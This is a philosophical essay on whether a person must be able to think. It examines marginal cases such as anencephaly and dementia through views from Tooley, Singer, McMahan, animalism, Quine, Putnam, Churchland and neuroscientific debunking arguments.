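Full moral status is the standing we give ordinary adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is roughly what "personhood" means in debates about fetuses and apes. If we use the word that way, the second premise is trivially true, but the conclusion is only about moral persons. The argument can refute a claim about metaphysical persons only if its second premise is that anything with this status is also a being of a certain mental kind, and that premise needs support.

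Some philosophers are surer of the first premise than of any theory that conflicts with it. G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands, because he was more certain that he had hands than of any philosophical premise to the contrary. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas argue in the same way, in *A Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status*, that people with profound intellectual disabilities are the equals of everyone else. They admit that they have no fully satisfying theory to explain this, and that the most satisfying one they know implies they are wrong.

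This seems a reasonable way to argue, since we do sometimes keep a belief and reject a theory because the belief is better supported. The encyclopedia reports that others object that strong convictions about moral status still need scrutiny, particularly when they conflict with other convictions. Singer gives them no presumptive weight at all. But Curtis and Vehmas are certain about how we should treat people, and it's much less obvious that anyone has a Moorean certainty about the second premise, which connects how we should treat people to a theory of what persons are.

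### Some human beings are not persons

The first response is to reject the first premise. Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, uses "person" in a purely moral sense, to mean something with a serious right to life. He argues that such a thing must have the concept of a self that continues over time, and must believe that it is itself such a self.

Tooley argues for this from the nature of rights. If you ask a friend to destroy your car and she does, she does not violate your right to it. Tooley infers that a right to something depends on being able to want it. He then argues that the right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences. If someone reprogrammed your brain with another person's memories, beliefs and character, he would destroy you without killing any organism. So to have this right, you must be able to want to go on existing as a subject. But nobody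 can want something without the concepts needed to describe it. A newborn almost certainly lacks the concept of a continuing self, so Tooley concludes that she is not a person.

People who are asleep do not seem to want anything, and someone who is depressed may say that he wants to die. Tooley therefore holds that a person keeps a right to something if he would want it were he not temporarily unconscious, emotionally unbalanced or conditioned not to want it. This covers the first two cases in the table, the sleeper and the patient under anaesthetic, because both still have their concepts.

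Tooley treats the claim that persons can think as a moral conclusion, not part of a definition. His argument depends on his account of rights, which has some odd results. A small child who inherits a house cannot yet want it in the relevant way, and Tooley is inclined to say that she has no right to it until she is older. Most people would probably say she owns the house now and somebody else is looking after it for her. If she can have a right to a house she cannot want, it is less clear why she can't have a right to a life she cannot want.

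Singer puts more weight on what a life is worth to the one who lives it. At a conference in Melbourne, he heard the doctor Frank Shann describe two babies in neighbouring beds. Bleeding had destroyed one baby's cortex, and the other had a defective heart. The first baby's brainstem still worked, so the law treated him as alive and his heart could not be given to the second. Both babies died. Some of the panel wanted to redefine death. Singer thought it better to say that the first baby was a living human being whose life was of no benefit to him, and to let his parents permit the transplant. He also suggests holding a ceremony about a month after birth, and not giving infants the same right to life as older people until then. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), he proposes replacing the idea that all human lives have equal value with a scale of value that also applies to animals.

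McMahan asked his students why killing one of them would be worse than killing a squirrel outside the window. They talked about planning, language and self-consciousness, and he cannot recall any student saying it was because they were human. He concludes that our higher status comes from our higher psychological capacities. This view makes it hard to explain why a human being with a chimpanzee's capacities should have more protection than a chimpanzee. Most people believe we may kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a human life, and nobody suggests doing this to a cognitively disabled human being.

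McMahan would mostly remove the inconsistency by treating animals better. But removing it completely would still leave some human beings with no more protection than some animals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes most thoughtful people would find abhorrent. McMahan also sees a difficulty about premature infants, whose capacities are no higher than those of fetuses of the same age. A threshold that permits late abortion because a fetus's capacities are limited would leave these infants unprotected too. *Beyond infanticide* argues that theories which allow infanticide also fail to forbid considerably worse things. Brison (2021), in *Valuing the Lives of People with Profound Intellectual Disabilities*, also wants to improve the standing of animals, but argues that comparing them with disabled people does not achieve this.

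This response leaves the thinking claim unchanged, but its moral implications are very hard to accept. A defender of the claim doesn't have to accept them. She can reject the second premise instead, and say that a child with anencephaly is not a metaphysical person but that we owe her as much as we owe anyone. Leuenberger, in *Who Gets to Be a Person?*, thinks that telling people that someone is not a person does harm that reassurances about moral status cannot undo. That may well be true, and would be a good reason for the defender to choose another word when she talks to the parents, but it is not evidence that the child is a person in the metaphysical sense.

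### Rational by nature

Early in the sixth century, Boethius defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. He was writing about how Christ could be one person with both a divine and a human nature. But a modern defender can apply his definition to every case in the table, because it depends on what kind of thing someone is, not on what she can do at the moment.

Patrick Lee and Robert George distinguish an ability someone can exercise immediately from a *basic natural capacity*, which a human being has from the beginning because of what she is. An embryo will develop the immediate ability to think if nothing goes wrong. A child with anencephaly never will, but on their view something has gone wrong with her because she has a rational nature, whereas we wouldn't say this of a daisy that cannot think. They add that developed abilities come in degrees, so if our worth depended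 on them, it would be hard to explain why cleverer people are not worth more.

On this response, the third premise is false because every human being can think, in the sense of "capacity" that matters. No discovery about a human being's brain could then refute the thinking claim, but only because "can think" now applies even to beings that will never have a thought. Someone who asked whether persons must be able to think, and was told that an anencephalic child can, could reasonably feel that he had asked a different question.

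The main objection is that it is unclear why the nature of a kind should affect the status of a member that lacks the relevant feature. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, calls the appeal to a kind's nature the "nature-of-the-kind argument" and rejects it because he thinks that how we should treat an individual depends on that individual's own properties. A defender will reply that an individual's nature is one of her own properties, not a statistic about other members of her kind. This reply requires that such natures exist, in roughly Aristotle's sense, and that biological species have them.

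McMahan also imagines a chimpanzee who receives gene therapy soon after birth and grows up with the mind of a ten-year-old child. If personhood depends on the nature she shares with other chimpanzees, she is not a person. If the therapy changed her nature, then natures depend on how particular brains develop, and it becomes harder to say that the anencephalic child has a rational nature. A defender might reply that the therapy gave the chimpanzee a new nature, while anencephaly only prevents the child's nature from showing itself, but the defender would then have to explain why the two cases differ.

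The answer may be genetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Liao bases full moral status on having the genetic basis for moral agency. The altered chimpanzee presumably has it. The child with anencephaly usually has it too, because the condition occurs when the tube that forms the brain fails to close in the first month of pregnancy, which can happen even if the genes for a brain are present. But almost every human embryo also has this basis, and some people with severe genetic disorders may not. Shelly Kagan suggests that it matters whether someone *could have been* a being with normal capacities. The philosopher David DeGrazia replies that even if such people are victims of bad luck, this does not explain why bad luck should confer moral status.

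### Personhood through other people

A third group of philosophers thinks it is a mistake to look for personhood inside the individual. Kittay argues that being someone's child, or being in another relationship of care, can itself matter to moral personhood. In an earlier essay, she describes a person as someone who can be in certain relationships and can shape the world of others as well as her own. Kittay's daughter does this by responding to people and to music, which she can do without constructing arguments about them.

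The American philosopher Hilde Lindemann treats personhood as a practice. A human being expresses feelings, wishes or thoughts with her body, and others recognise and respond to them. Their responses help to make her a particular someone. Lindemann calls this "holding" a person in her identity. Families do it for babies who do not yet know who they are, and they can do it for a grandfather with dementia by playing his records and reminding him of his jokes. Her examples include a baby sister born with hydrocephalus, whom her family treated as one of them throughout her short life.

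Some African philosophers have also made personhood depend on community, though this does not always include more people. Ifeanyi Menkiti, drawing on the saying "I am because we are", argued in 1984 that a community gradually makes an individual into a person as he takes on its obligations. One can do this well or badly, and newborns have not yet begun. Kwame Gyekye objected that this makes the community far too important and neglects the reason and moral sense that individuals bring to it. Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, bases moral status on the capacity to take part in friendly relationships. In his view, a being that can only receive friendship has less status than one that can also give it. But he thinks that a severely disabled human being has a higher status than an animal with the same abilities, because human beings are better able to include her in a shared life.

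Relationships might also help someone think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers suggest that a trustee can be a kind of mental prosthesis. By watching carefully what a disabled woman enjoys and avoids, he can help her form a conception of a good life that is still hers. This is plausible when he does part of the thinking. If he does all of it, it is hard to see why the thinking would be hers. The proposal therefore works best for people who can already think a little, and they were not exceptions to the claim that a person must be able to think.

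The obvious worry about relational views is that they exclude a human being who has no relationships. If being held by others makes someone a person, she would stop being one when her community stopped holding her, and slave-owners could have made it true that slaves were not persons. Kittay can avoid this by requiring only the capacity for relationships, and Metz does something similar. But that capacity belongs to the individual, and a child with anencephaly may have it only in Metz's very thin sense that others can care for her. Lindemann's practice also begins with some mental activity for others to recognise. So the versions that best avoid the worry about abandonment tend to exclude the child with anencephaly, unless being cared for is enough.

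Relational theories are mostly about moral persons. Read that way, they use "person" in a different sense and do not contradict a claim about metaphysical persons. *Discoursive humanity as a transcendental basis for cognitive disability ethics and policies* suggests something similar about the dispute between Kittay and McMahan. It describes attempts to show that either side has the absolute truth as vain, and proposes discussing the convictions behind them instead. But a relational philosopher could reject the distinction between moral and metaphysical persons, as Chappell does, and say that there is no further fact about what persons are apart from our life with one another. If she is right, and if that life includes people who cannot think, she has a rebutting defeater for the claim that a person must be able to think. But she has to establish that there is no such further fact before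 anyone has a reason to give up that claim.

### Organisms that think for part of their lives

The daughter may care at least as much about whether the patient is her mother as about whether the patient is a person. In *The Human Animal* (1997), Eric Olson defends *animalism*, the view that each of us is a human organism. On this view, the patient can be her mother.

Olson argues that you are the animal sitting in your chair. That animal has a working human brain, so it presumably thinks. You are also in the chair and thinking. If you were not the animal, the chair would hold two thinkers with exactly the same thoughts, and you could not know which one you were. It is simpler to say that you are the animal. But that animal was once an embryo with no brain, and it might one day survive for years without being able to think. So if you are the animal, you existed before you could think, and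 you might still exist after you lose that ability.

On this view "person" may name a phase of an organism's life, in the way that "apprentice" does. Suppose that Ann becomes able to think as a small child and permanently loses the ability at eighty, and that her body lives for another three years. We can put times into the thinking claim, writing P(x, t) for "x is a person at t" and T(x, t) for "x can think at t":

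> □ ∀x ∀t (P(x, t) → T(x, t))

If being a person is a phase that requires thinking, Ann still exists in her last three years but is no longer a person, so she is not an example of a person who cannot think. Her case refutes only the de re claim. Animalism therefore implies that we are not essentially thinkers, but it gives no reason to deny that every person can think.

It also offers an explanation of what the daughter says. She may be right that the woman in the bed is her mother, and may express this by saying "she is still a person", because "she is not a person" sounds like "she is gone". If so, the sentence seems true because a related claim, that the woman is her mother, is true. This makes the sentence weaker evidence against the thinking claim, although the daughter might insist that she meant exactly what she said.

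Most opponents of animalism begin with an imagined transplant. If surgeons moved your cerebrum into another skull, and the person who woke up had your memories and character, it seems you would have gone with it. Olson has to say that you stayed behind without a cerebrum. Baker would say that you and the animal are made of the same matter without being the same thing, like a statue and its lump of bronze, so there are not two separate thinkers in your chair. On her view, Ann stops existing at eighty. McMahan thinks we are minds that depend on a brain, and that we begin to exist when the brain first becomes able to produce consciousness. This implies that in a case of anencephaly there is a living organism but never anyone of our sort.

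Animalism alone does not determine when the phase begins. Lee and George also think we are organisms, but they count us as persons for as long as we exist because, in their view, we have a rational nature throughout. An animalist who takes "person" to name a phase needs a separate reason for doing so, and that reason will usually be that persons must be able to think. So Olson's theory is compatible with that claim but does little to support it.

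### Persons by degree

Leuenberger doubts that there is an answer to whether the newborn is a person, which all of these views assume. She calls personhood a *thick* concept, one that both describes someone and implies how we should treat them. It is also vague, because the capacities philosophers usually list, such as self-awareness and autonomy, come in several varieties and in degrees, and biology does not determine how much of them is enough. Any line we drew would be arbitrary and could have serious consequences for those just below it. She therefore thinks marginal cases should remain undecided.

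We do not think that more intelligent people have a higher moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually treat moral status as having a threshold, with everyone above it equal. It is difficult to explain why a small difference at the threshold matters so much when differences above it do not matter at all. But most people would find a sliding scale among adults even harder to accept.

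The thinking claim can be true even if "person" and "can think" are both vague. It may be indeterminate when a boy becomes a man, but every man is still older than he was as a boy. Similarly, it may be indeterminate both whether a newborn is a person and whether she can think. Such vagueness would be a problem for the claim only if some acceptable way of making both terms precise counted somebody as a person but not as able to think.

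Leuenberger's positive proposal is more of a threat to the view that a person must be able to think. On a *pattern theory*, a person is a cluster of interacting features whose importance differs from one individual to another, and we should describe marginal cases as different types of person that call for different treatment. Such a theory need not make any single feature necessary. She lists moral agency, autonomy, self-awareness, narration and rationality as what makes someone a person, and nothing could have any of these in a full sense without being able to think. But her list for a self also includes bodily, emotional and social dimensions. If those alone were enough to make someone a person, a woman who responded to her family with obvious affection might count as one even if she had never had a thought.

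## Whether the concept of a person could be revised

The cases so far have kept the concept of a person fixed and tested the claim that a person must be able to think. But people sometimes revise their concepts as well as their opinions. Before general relativity, most scientists could not imagine any experience that would make them give up Euclid's geometry as a description of actual space, but they later did. A philosopher who thinks any belief could be given up in this way will think the same of beliefs about persons.

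### Quine's web of belief

The best-known argument for that view comes from Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. Quine attacked the idea that some statements, which philosophers call *analytic*, are true purely because of what their words mean, such as "All bachelors are unmarried." He argued that each of the usual explanations of this idea relied on something just as obscure. For instance, a rule book might list the analytic statements of a language, but we still wouldn't know what it meant to call them analytic.

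Quine's other argument is that we never test a belief entirely by itself. A woman who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none will normally give up her belief about the houses, but she could decide that she is hallucinating instead. She could keep any belief if she changed her other beliefs drastically enough. She could also give up any belief, including a law of logic. Some physicists had proposed dropping the law of excluded middle, that either a statement or its negation is true, to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine saw no difference in principle between this and replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's, and concluded that "no statement is immune to revision".

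Suppose a scan indicates that a patient cannot think, and her family is certain that she is a person. The doctors could distrust the scan, deny that she is a person, or drop the claim that every person can think. On Quine's view, all three are allowed, and the best choice is the one that leaves our beliefs simplest and disturbs them least. This doesn't settle much when the parties disagree about what counts as a disturbance. It also helps defenders of the claim that every person can think less than they might hope. They can always keep the claim, but Quine thinks we could keep any belief in this way, even an ordinary one such as that there are brick houses on Elm Street.

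Tsou (2010) explains in *Putnam's Account of Apriority and Scientific Change* that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam read Quine as arguing mainly from history. Scientists had abandoned principles they once thought would hold for all time. Putnam added that such principles had a special status while they lasted. No single experiment could overturn Newton's laws, because physicists relied on those laws to interpret experiments. Only a whole rival theory could overturn them. Putnam called such principles *contextually a priori*, meaning that observations cannot overturn them given what people know at the time.

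The claim that a person must be able to think might be open to revision in the way Euclid's geometry was. If so, the argument by elimination could not detect it, since people who looked for an exception to Euclid in 1800 would have found none either. But the history of physics is only weak evidence about persons. Newton's laws were replaced by a theory that made better predictions, and it is hard to say what anyone would predict better by allowing for persons who cannot think. Also, mathematicians before Einstein could already describe a curved three-dimensional space as a surface inside a four-dimensional Euclidean one, so they knew that an alternative to Euclid made sense. The nearest equivalent for persons is probably a relational theory, which its supporters haven't yet explained as clearly.

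### Disbelief and incomprehension

Grice and Strawson replied to Quine in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956). They imagine a man who says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. We assume he is exaggerating, and when he insists, we don't believe him. But if the child came in, explained the theory and answered questions about it, we would have to admit he was right. Now suppose he says that the three-year-old is an adult. We guess he means the child is very mature, or has some condition that stops further growth. When he says no, the child is just an adult, we no longer understand him, and no child he could show us would make us say he had been literally right.

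We can try the same thing with a man who says that his neighbour is a person but cannot think. At first we would probably take this as a rude remark about the neighbour's intelligence. If the man says he means it literally, we may guess that the neighbour is in a coma, and then we understand him whether or not we agree. If he says instead that the neighbour is up and about and chatting over the fence, has never had a thought, and is still a person, many of us would stop following him. The defender needs the claim to be incomprehensible in both cases, but we can understand it when the neighbour is in a coma.

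Grice and Strawson are willing to grant Quine that we might give up any sentence. But we can do this either by admitting that the sentence was false or by changing one of its concepts so that it says something else. If everybody began to use "adult" for anyone over two, "Some three-year-olds are adults" would become true, but nobody would have discovered anything about children. If future philosophers announce that some persons cannot think, the defender can likewise say that they have changed the concept of a person and that her claim is still true as she meant it.

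This reply works only if nobody could reject her claim without changing the meaning of "person", and she has to show that. Grice and Strawson admit that in some cases, perhaps in science, there may be no point in asking whether people have changed a concept or an opinion. Kinetic energy may be an example. According to Tsou, physicists before Einstein treated ½mv² as the definition of kinetic energy, and Einstein replaced it with a more complicated law. Yet it seems perverse to say that earlier physicists were right about something else, rather than slightly wrong about kinetic energy. So even if thinking is part of the definition of a person, someone who drops that requirement may still be talking about persons.

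### Understanding a claim and denying it

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson argues more directly against the link between meaning and agreement. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he argues that someone can understand even "Every vixen is a vixen" without being inclined to accept it. Many philosophers have held that anyone who understands a conceptual truth must be inclined to accept it.

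He describes two men who reject it. Peter thinks that a sentence beginning "every vixen" can be true only if there are vixens. He has also read on the internet that there are no foxes, and that the intelligence services faked the evidence for them. Stephen rejects all of this, but he worries about vagueness. He thinks that some ancestors of modern foxes were neither definitely vixens nor definitely not, so on his theory of vagueness the sentence is not quite true. Both men learned English in the usual way and use "every" and "vixen" as everyone else does in nearly all other sentences. They are mistaken, but they can argue with their opponents about the same question, so it seems wrong to say that they don't understand the sentence.

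If this is right, understanding the word "person" doesn't require accepting that persons can think. Chappell, who denies it, is plainly not confused about English. Some critics reply that Peter and Stephen only half understand their words, and borrow the rest of the meaning from speakers who use them properly. This may be true of them, but it would be odd to say this about philosophers who have spent years writing about persons.

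Williamson's argument weakens the view that the thinking claim is indefeasible, because someone who can understand a claim and doubt it can also have reasons for doubting it. But the argument gives no reason to think the claim is false. It is necessarily true that every vixen is a vixen, even though Peter's theory about the intelligence services leads him to doubt it.

### Putnam's unrevisable truth

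Putnam had agreed with Quine for years, but in *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth* (1978) he tried to find a claim that it could never be rational to give up. He chose a very weak law of logic, that not every statement is both true and false.

Scientists gave up Euclidean geometry for a theory that nobody could have described in advance. But we already know that if we gave up Putnam's law, we would have to accept a theory consisting of every statement together with its negation. That theory would predict that your hand has five fingers, that it has seven, and that it has neither five nor seven, and we know that these predictions can't all come true.

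Putnam says that this is more than a failure to picture something. Suppose he has a sheet of paper in a box and predicts that it will be a colour nobody has ever seen. We can't picture the colour, but the prediction makes sense. If he predicts that the paper will be red all over and also not red, in the same sense, we understand his words and know that what he describes is impossible.

He soon published doubts about this. In a note of February 1977, he suggested that we might still abandon the law by giving up the concepts of truth and falsity and working with proof instead, as some mathematicians do. By December he thought this failed, because those mathematicians would say they were correcting an analysis of truth, not giving up the concept. He also recalled the philosopher Gareth Evans's remark that if we can revise a statement only in a certain way, there is a conditional that we can't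 revise at all. In this case, the conditional would be that if we do not have to give up the classical notions of truth and falsity, then not every statement is both true and false.

The claim that a person must be able to think lacks the protection that Putnam's law has. Someone who believes that a child with anencephaly is a person need not believe every statement and its negation. We know what she believes about the child, and it is compatible with her other opinions. Evans's remark looks more promising for the claim's defender. If we could give up the defender's claim only by giving up our concept of a person, nothing could overturn the conditional that if we keep the concept, every person can think. But the defender's opponents don't accept that this is the only way. Chappell thinks she is describing the concept we already have, and describing it better than the defender does.

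Putnam adds that philosophers seldom need to prove that a claim is unrevisable. For most purposes, it is enough that we can't now describe circumstances in which giving up the claim would be rational. The argument by elimination is meant to establish something like this more modest result, but the patients who cannot think also make that hard to establish.

### Robot cats and living pencils

Whether a discovery would change our opinions or our concepts also depends on how a word comes to apply to things. In 1962 Putnam imagined discovering that cats had always been robots controlled from Mars. He thought we would say that cats had turned out to be robots. Jerrold Katz disagreed, arguing that if cats are by definition animals, we should conclude that there are no cats. On his view, anyone who says "Cats are robots" can only mean that the things he has been calling cats are robots.

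In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam answers that Katz misdescribes ordinary English. It would be sensible to say "There have never been any cats" if we found out that we had all been hallucinating, but very strange to say it if the things we call cats turned out to be robots. He thinks this is because we use "cat" for whatever has the same underlying nature as the normal examples around us, and we can be wrong about what that nature is.

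Putnam extends this to things people make. In an example he owes to Rogers Albritton, we look at pencils under an electron microscope and find nerves and other organs, then spy on them and see them spawn. Putnam thinks we could say that pencils had turned out to be organisms, though he finds Katz's kind of answer more plausible for pencils than for cats. Some words have a single criterion and seem not to allow such surprises. A hunter is someone who hunts, so if nobody has ever hunted, there have never been any hunters. But Putnam suspects that few words are like this, since paediatricians could turn out to be Martian spies.

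These stories are about what we might discover, and they don't show that there could be robot cats. Putnam holds that if our pencils are artefacts, then pencils are artefacts in every possible world. On his view, pencil-like organisms on another planet would not be pencils. It seems that cats might turn out to be robots, that they are necessarily animals, and that we already know they are not robots. The doctoral dissertation *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990) examines how all three claims can be true. One natural answer is that our knowledge is defeasible. We know that cats are animals, but we could find evidence, perhaps misleading, that would make it unreasonable to keep believing it.

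A story in which persons turn out not to think could show that we might have to give up the claim that a person must be able to think. But if the persons we have actually met do think, and could not be persons without that ability, the story would not show that there could be a person who cannot think.

### Bodies that move by remote control

Suppose a biologist called Ruth discovers that every human body, including her own, moves by remote control and that no thinking happens inside it. She must be thinking to discover this, so her thinking must happen somewhere else. If it happens in a tank on Mars, she has learned something surprising about where she thinks, but not that she can't think. If everyone else has a tank too, persons can still think, and Locke would say that each person is wherever their consciousness is.

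For the case to include persons who can't think, everyone except Ruth must have no thought at all. Ruth has an ordinary brain, so that somebody can find this out. All the other bodies are like the neighbour whose receiver turned static into sensible remarks by pure chance.

Ruth might conclude that other persons have turned out not to think. Putnam's cat example suggests this conclusion, which would refute the thinking claim. She learned the word "person" as she learned "cat", from examples rather than from a definition, and the examples are still there. If one of the bodies is in the kitchen filling the kettle, "There's nobody in the kitchen" sounds almost as strange as "There are no cats" did when the robot was on the sofa.

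Or Ruth might conclude that she has been the only person all along. This is Katz's view, and it is compatible with the thinking claim. The main reason to accept it is that "person" doesn't seem to depend on physical nature in the way that "cat" does. Putnam says that if we found tiger-like creatures on Mars with a silicon-based chemistry, whether we should call them tigers would depend on the context. But Martians with the same chemistry who could negotiate a treaty would be persons in any context. The word seems to apply to them because they have minds, which the bodies around Ruth lack.

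A supporter of the first verdict can reasonably reply that one word can cover things with different natures. "Jade", for instance, applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look and feel alike but have quite different chemistry. Putnam says that when a word's examples have too little in common underneath, their superficial characteristics determine what the word applies to. Human beings and Martians both talk, keep appointments and complain about the weather. So do the bodies in Ruth's town, and perhaps that is enough to make them persons.

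But on the ordinary view, human beings and Martians also share something less superficial: both can think. We usually take their conversation as a sign of this. Ruth can think too, and she is one of her own examples of a person. The other bodies then look more like organisms that pass for pencils on a planet where some pencils are real. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Ruth is only one example among billions, and a supporter of the first verdict could say that she is the exception.

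Ruth could instead argue, as Moore might have done, that she is surer that her sister is a person than she is of any general claim about persons. Philosophers use this argument quite effectively for disabled human beings, but it seems weaker here. Ruth was sure about her sister largely because she believed that her sister loved her and understood what she said, and she has just learned that this was false. The parents of a child with anencephaly, by contrast, may never have relied on any such belief.

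The second verdict seems better for metaphysical persons. The first may be correct for an everyday sense of the word, in which a person is just a human being. Ruth can say without contradiction that there are forty people at a party and none of the others can think. Putnam allows that "pencil" may have two uses, one for whatever our examples are and one for whatever meets the criterion, and "person" probably does too. An argument that relies on the claim that a person must be able to think has to use "person" in the second way throughout.

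### Eliminative materialism

Ruth still had thoughts after her discovery, but the philosopher Paul Churchland questioned whether anyone has beliefs at all. In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), he argued that our everyday explanations of one another, in terms of beliefs and desires, amount to a theory, and that the theory is probably false. He thought it explained almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how anyone catches a ball while running, had hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and fitted badly with what neuroscientists were finding in the brain. He expected us to conclude that beliefs don't exist, as chemists concluded about phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things released.

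Suppose he was right, and suppose also that nothing can think unless it can have beliefs. These three statements can't all be true:

1. Every person can think.
2. There are persons.
3. Nothing can think.

Someone who accepts the third statement has to reject at least one of the others, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Churchland continued to write about people, and imagined future people describing their inner lives in the language of neuroscience. This suggests that he would keep the second statement and drop the first. But a defender of the first can drop the second, and say that there are no persons for the same reason that there are no witches. Chemists similarly rejected phlogiston, which was supposed to be what burning things release, because they found that it didn't exist, not because they found phlogiston that burning things failed to release.

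This choice is harder than Ruth's because there are no thinkers left to compare everyone else with. Anyone who believes the first statement would have to say that she isn't a person and that there have never been any. Most people would rather give up the first statement, or decide that "person" had always meant something closer to "human being".

We may not have to drop either. If there are no beliefs, it doesn't obviously follow that there is no thinking. Churchland's future people still solve problems, plan journeys and correct one another's mistakes. People were badly wrong about the stars for thousands of years, but when astronomers corrected them, nobody concluded that there were no stars. Thinking might similarly turn out to be real but very different from what we supposed. The philosopher Stephen Stich, who once found eliminativism attractive, later pointed out that whether we were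 wrong about a thing or it never existed depends on a theory of how words refer, and that philosophers don't agree on one. If thinking is more like the stars than like phlogiston, Churchland's theory might be entirely true without affecting the claim that persons can think.

The theory may also be impossible to believe, since it says that nobody has beliefs. In 1987 Baker called accepting such a view "cognitive suicide", because anyone who accepts it gives up the right to say that she accepts it, means it, or has reasons for it. Churchland had already used a parody in 1981 to answer the general charge that the theory refutes itself. In the parody, a vitalist, who thinks that every living thing contains a vital spirit, argues that if his opponent were right to deny this, the opponent would be dead and unable to say anything. The vitalist's argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Churchland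 thought that the charge against his own theory does the same, because it assumes that only beliefs can give words their meaning.

The parody shows that the theory could be true. Presumably nothing in the universe had a belief before there was life. But the parody doesn't show how the theory could give anyone a reason to change her mind. If Churchland is right, there are no beliefs for a defeater to remove, and until somebody explains what takes the place of reasons, it is unclear what the evidence for his theory is supposed to do. A reader of Churchland can become less confident that she has beliefs, and so less confident that there are persons who think, but she can't consistently come to believe that she has no beliefs.

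### Redefining "person"

Philosophers and scientists also change concepts on purpose. Rudolf Carnap gave the example of "fish", which people once used for almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists found it more useful to group animals by features such as gills and cold blood, and gave "fish" a narrower meaning. Carnap thought that a good replacement should resemble the old concept, but should also be more exact, lead to more discoveries and be as simple as possible. Strawson objected that a replacement doesn't help someone puzzled by the original concept. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

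Both points seem right, and which one applies depends on what people wanted from the old concept. Sailors and zoologists wanted to know which sea creatures were alike, and the new concept of a fish was more useful for that, so it is fair to say it corrected the old one. The philosopher Sally Haslanger similarly recommends asking what purpose a concept serves, and then whether a different one would serve it better.

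"Person" has served more than one purpose. Locke used it to say who is answerable for what. Extending the word to beings that have never had a thought may be kind, but it can't answer Locke's question better, since nobody holds such beings answerable for anything; it answers a different question. Other people use "person" mainly to mark out those whom nobody may kill for their organs. They may come to think that the ability to think was always a poor guide to this, just as living in the sea was a poor guide to being a fish, and then the new definition would be a correction for their purpose.

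It is therefore difficult to judge a proposal to count a child with anencephaly as a person until its author says what she wants the word for. Her proposal fails if she wants it for Locke's purpose, but may succeed if she wants it for the moral one. Even then, it would not affect the claim that a person must be able to think, because that claim was about metaphysical persons. Grice and Strawson would say that she has given the sentence a new sense. She may still have given us a good reason to use the old sense less often, for instance if doctors keep treating whether a patient can think as settling how they should look after him.

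An institution can extend the word "person" to new cases without showing that they can think. New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, and it did not have to reject Locke's view that a person is a thinking being to do so. A hospital ethics committee could likewise decide, perhaps for excellent reasons, that "person" will cover every patient on its wards, but a doctor who wanted to know whether one of those patients could think would still have to order a brain scan.

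## Where the intuition comes from

Someone could keep the same concept of a person but lose her reason for believing that a person must be able to think, if she learned that the claim seems true to her because of something unconnected with its truth. Philosophers call an argument that tries to show this a debunking argument, and if it works, it supplies an undercutting defeater. The neuroscientists Martha Farah and Andrea Heberlein have tried to debunk the broader idea that the world contains persons at all.

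### A brain system for persons

Farah and Heberlein (2007), in *Personhood and Neuroscience*, start from the poor record of attempts to define a person. The ethicist Joseph Fletcher proposed that human beings with an IQ below 20 are definitely not persons, which is precise but arbitrary. Criteria based on the brain are arbitrary too. If a healthy man lost neurons one at a time from the relevant areas, his abilities would mostly fade gradually, and he would not stop being a person with the loss of any single neuron.

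Several critics answered that most concepts are vague. In their *Response to Open Peer Commentaries on "Personhood and Neuroscience"*, published the same year, Farah and Heberlein say that "person" has a worse problem. People who disagree about whether a lamp is furniture still agree that it is more like furniture than a doorknob is, and less like furniture than a sofa is. But they don't agree on how to rank a patient in a vegetative state, a fetus and an ape as persons.

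So Farah and Heberlein look for another explanation of why we are so sure that persons exist. They think the brain has a separate system for representing people. Patients with prosopagnosia cannot recognise human faces, but some of them recognise other objects well, sometimes even animal faces. Other patients recognise human faces but have trouble with objects. When volunteers in a scanner played rock-paper-scissors against random moves, an area at the front of the brain was more active if they believed their opponent was human.

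This system seems hard to switch off. One man with prosopagnosia did better with upside-down faces than upright ones, apparently because he couldn't stop his damaged system from interfering when faces were upright. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around, which most viewers find hard to describe without words like "wants" and "tries". But a patient whose amygdala had degenerated on both sides of the brain described the film in purely physical terms.

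The system also seems to be innate. Within half an hour of birth, babies' eyes follow a moving pattern more if it looks like a face. A boy who suffered damage to his visual cortex on his first day of life never learned to recognise faces, although he was fairly good at recognising other objects.

Farah and Heberlein conclude that personhood is a kind of illusion. If the brain had one system for red and another for all other colours, a reddish-orange scarf would weakly activate the red system, and we would feel that the scarf was either red or not, even though we couldn't say where red began. They think something similar happens with persons. Knowing about the system doesn't remove the impression, just as knowing how an optical illusion works doesn't make it go away.

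Some of this evidence is weaker than it looked in 2007. *Social Cognition through the Lens of Cognitive and Clinical Neuroscience* describes a rival view, that the brain's face area handles whatever we are expert at telling apart. This view is supported by the finding that the area also becomes active in people who have learned to identify unfamiliar artificial objects. Farah and Heberlein also cite an experiment in which players of a computer game were more generous when the screen showed cartoon eyes, but two meta-analyses published in 2017 found no such effect overall. Their general point about triggers doesn't depend on that experiment. According to *Neural mechanisms underlying visual pareidolia processing*, the face area also responds when people see faces in things that have none.

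The Italian article *Neuroscienze e persona* objects that the concept of a person can't be innate, because it emerged gradually and unevenly in history. Farah and Heberlein could reply that newborns only need a tendency to pick out faces, not a concept of a person. But if the tendency is innate and people worked out the concept later, partly by arguing about it, then explaining the tendency does not yet explain the concept.

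### A film projector and a smoke alarm

Christopher Buford and Fritz Allhoff, and separately Zahra Meghani, replied to Farah and Heberlein that the causes of a belief do not by themselves show that it is false, or even unreliable. Even if we have an innate mechanism for projecting a concept onto the world, and have failed to find criteria for applying it, some things may still fit the concept.

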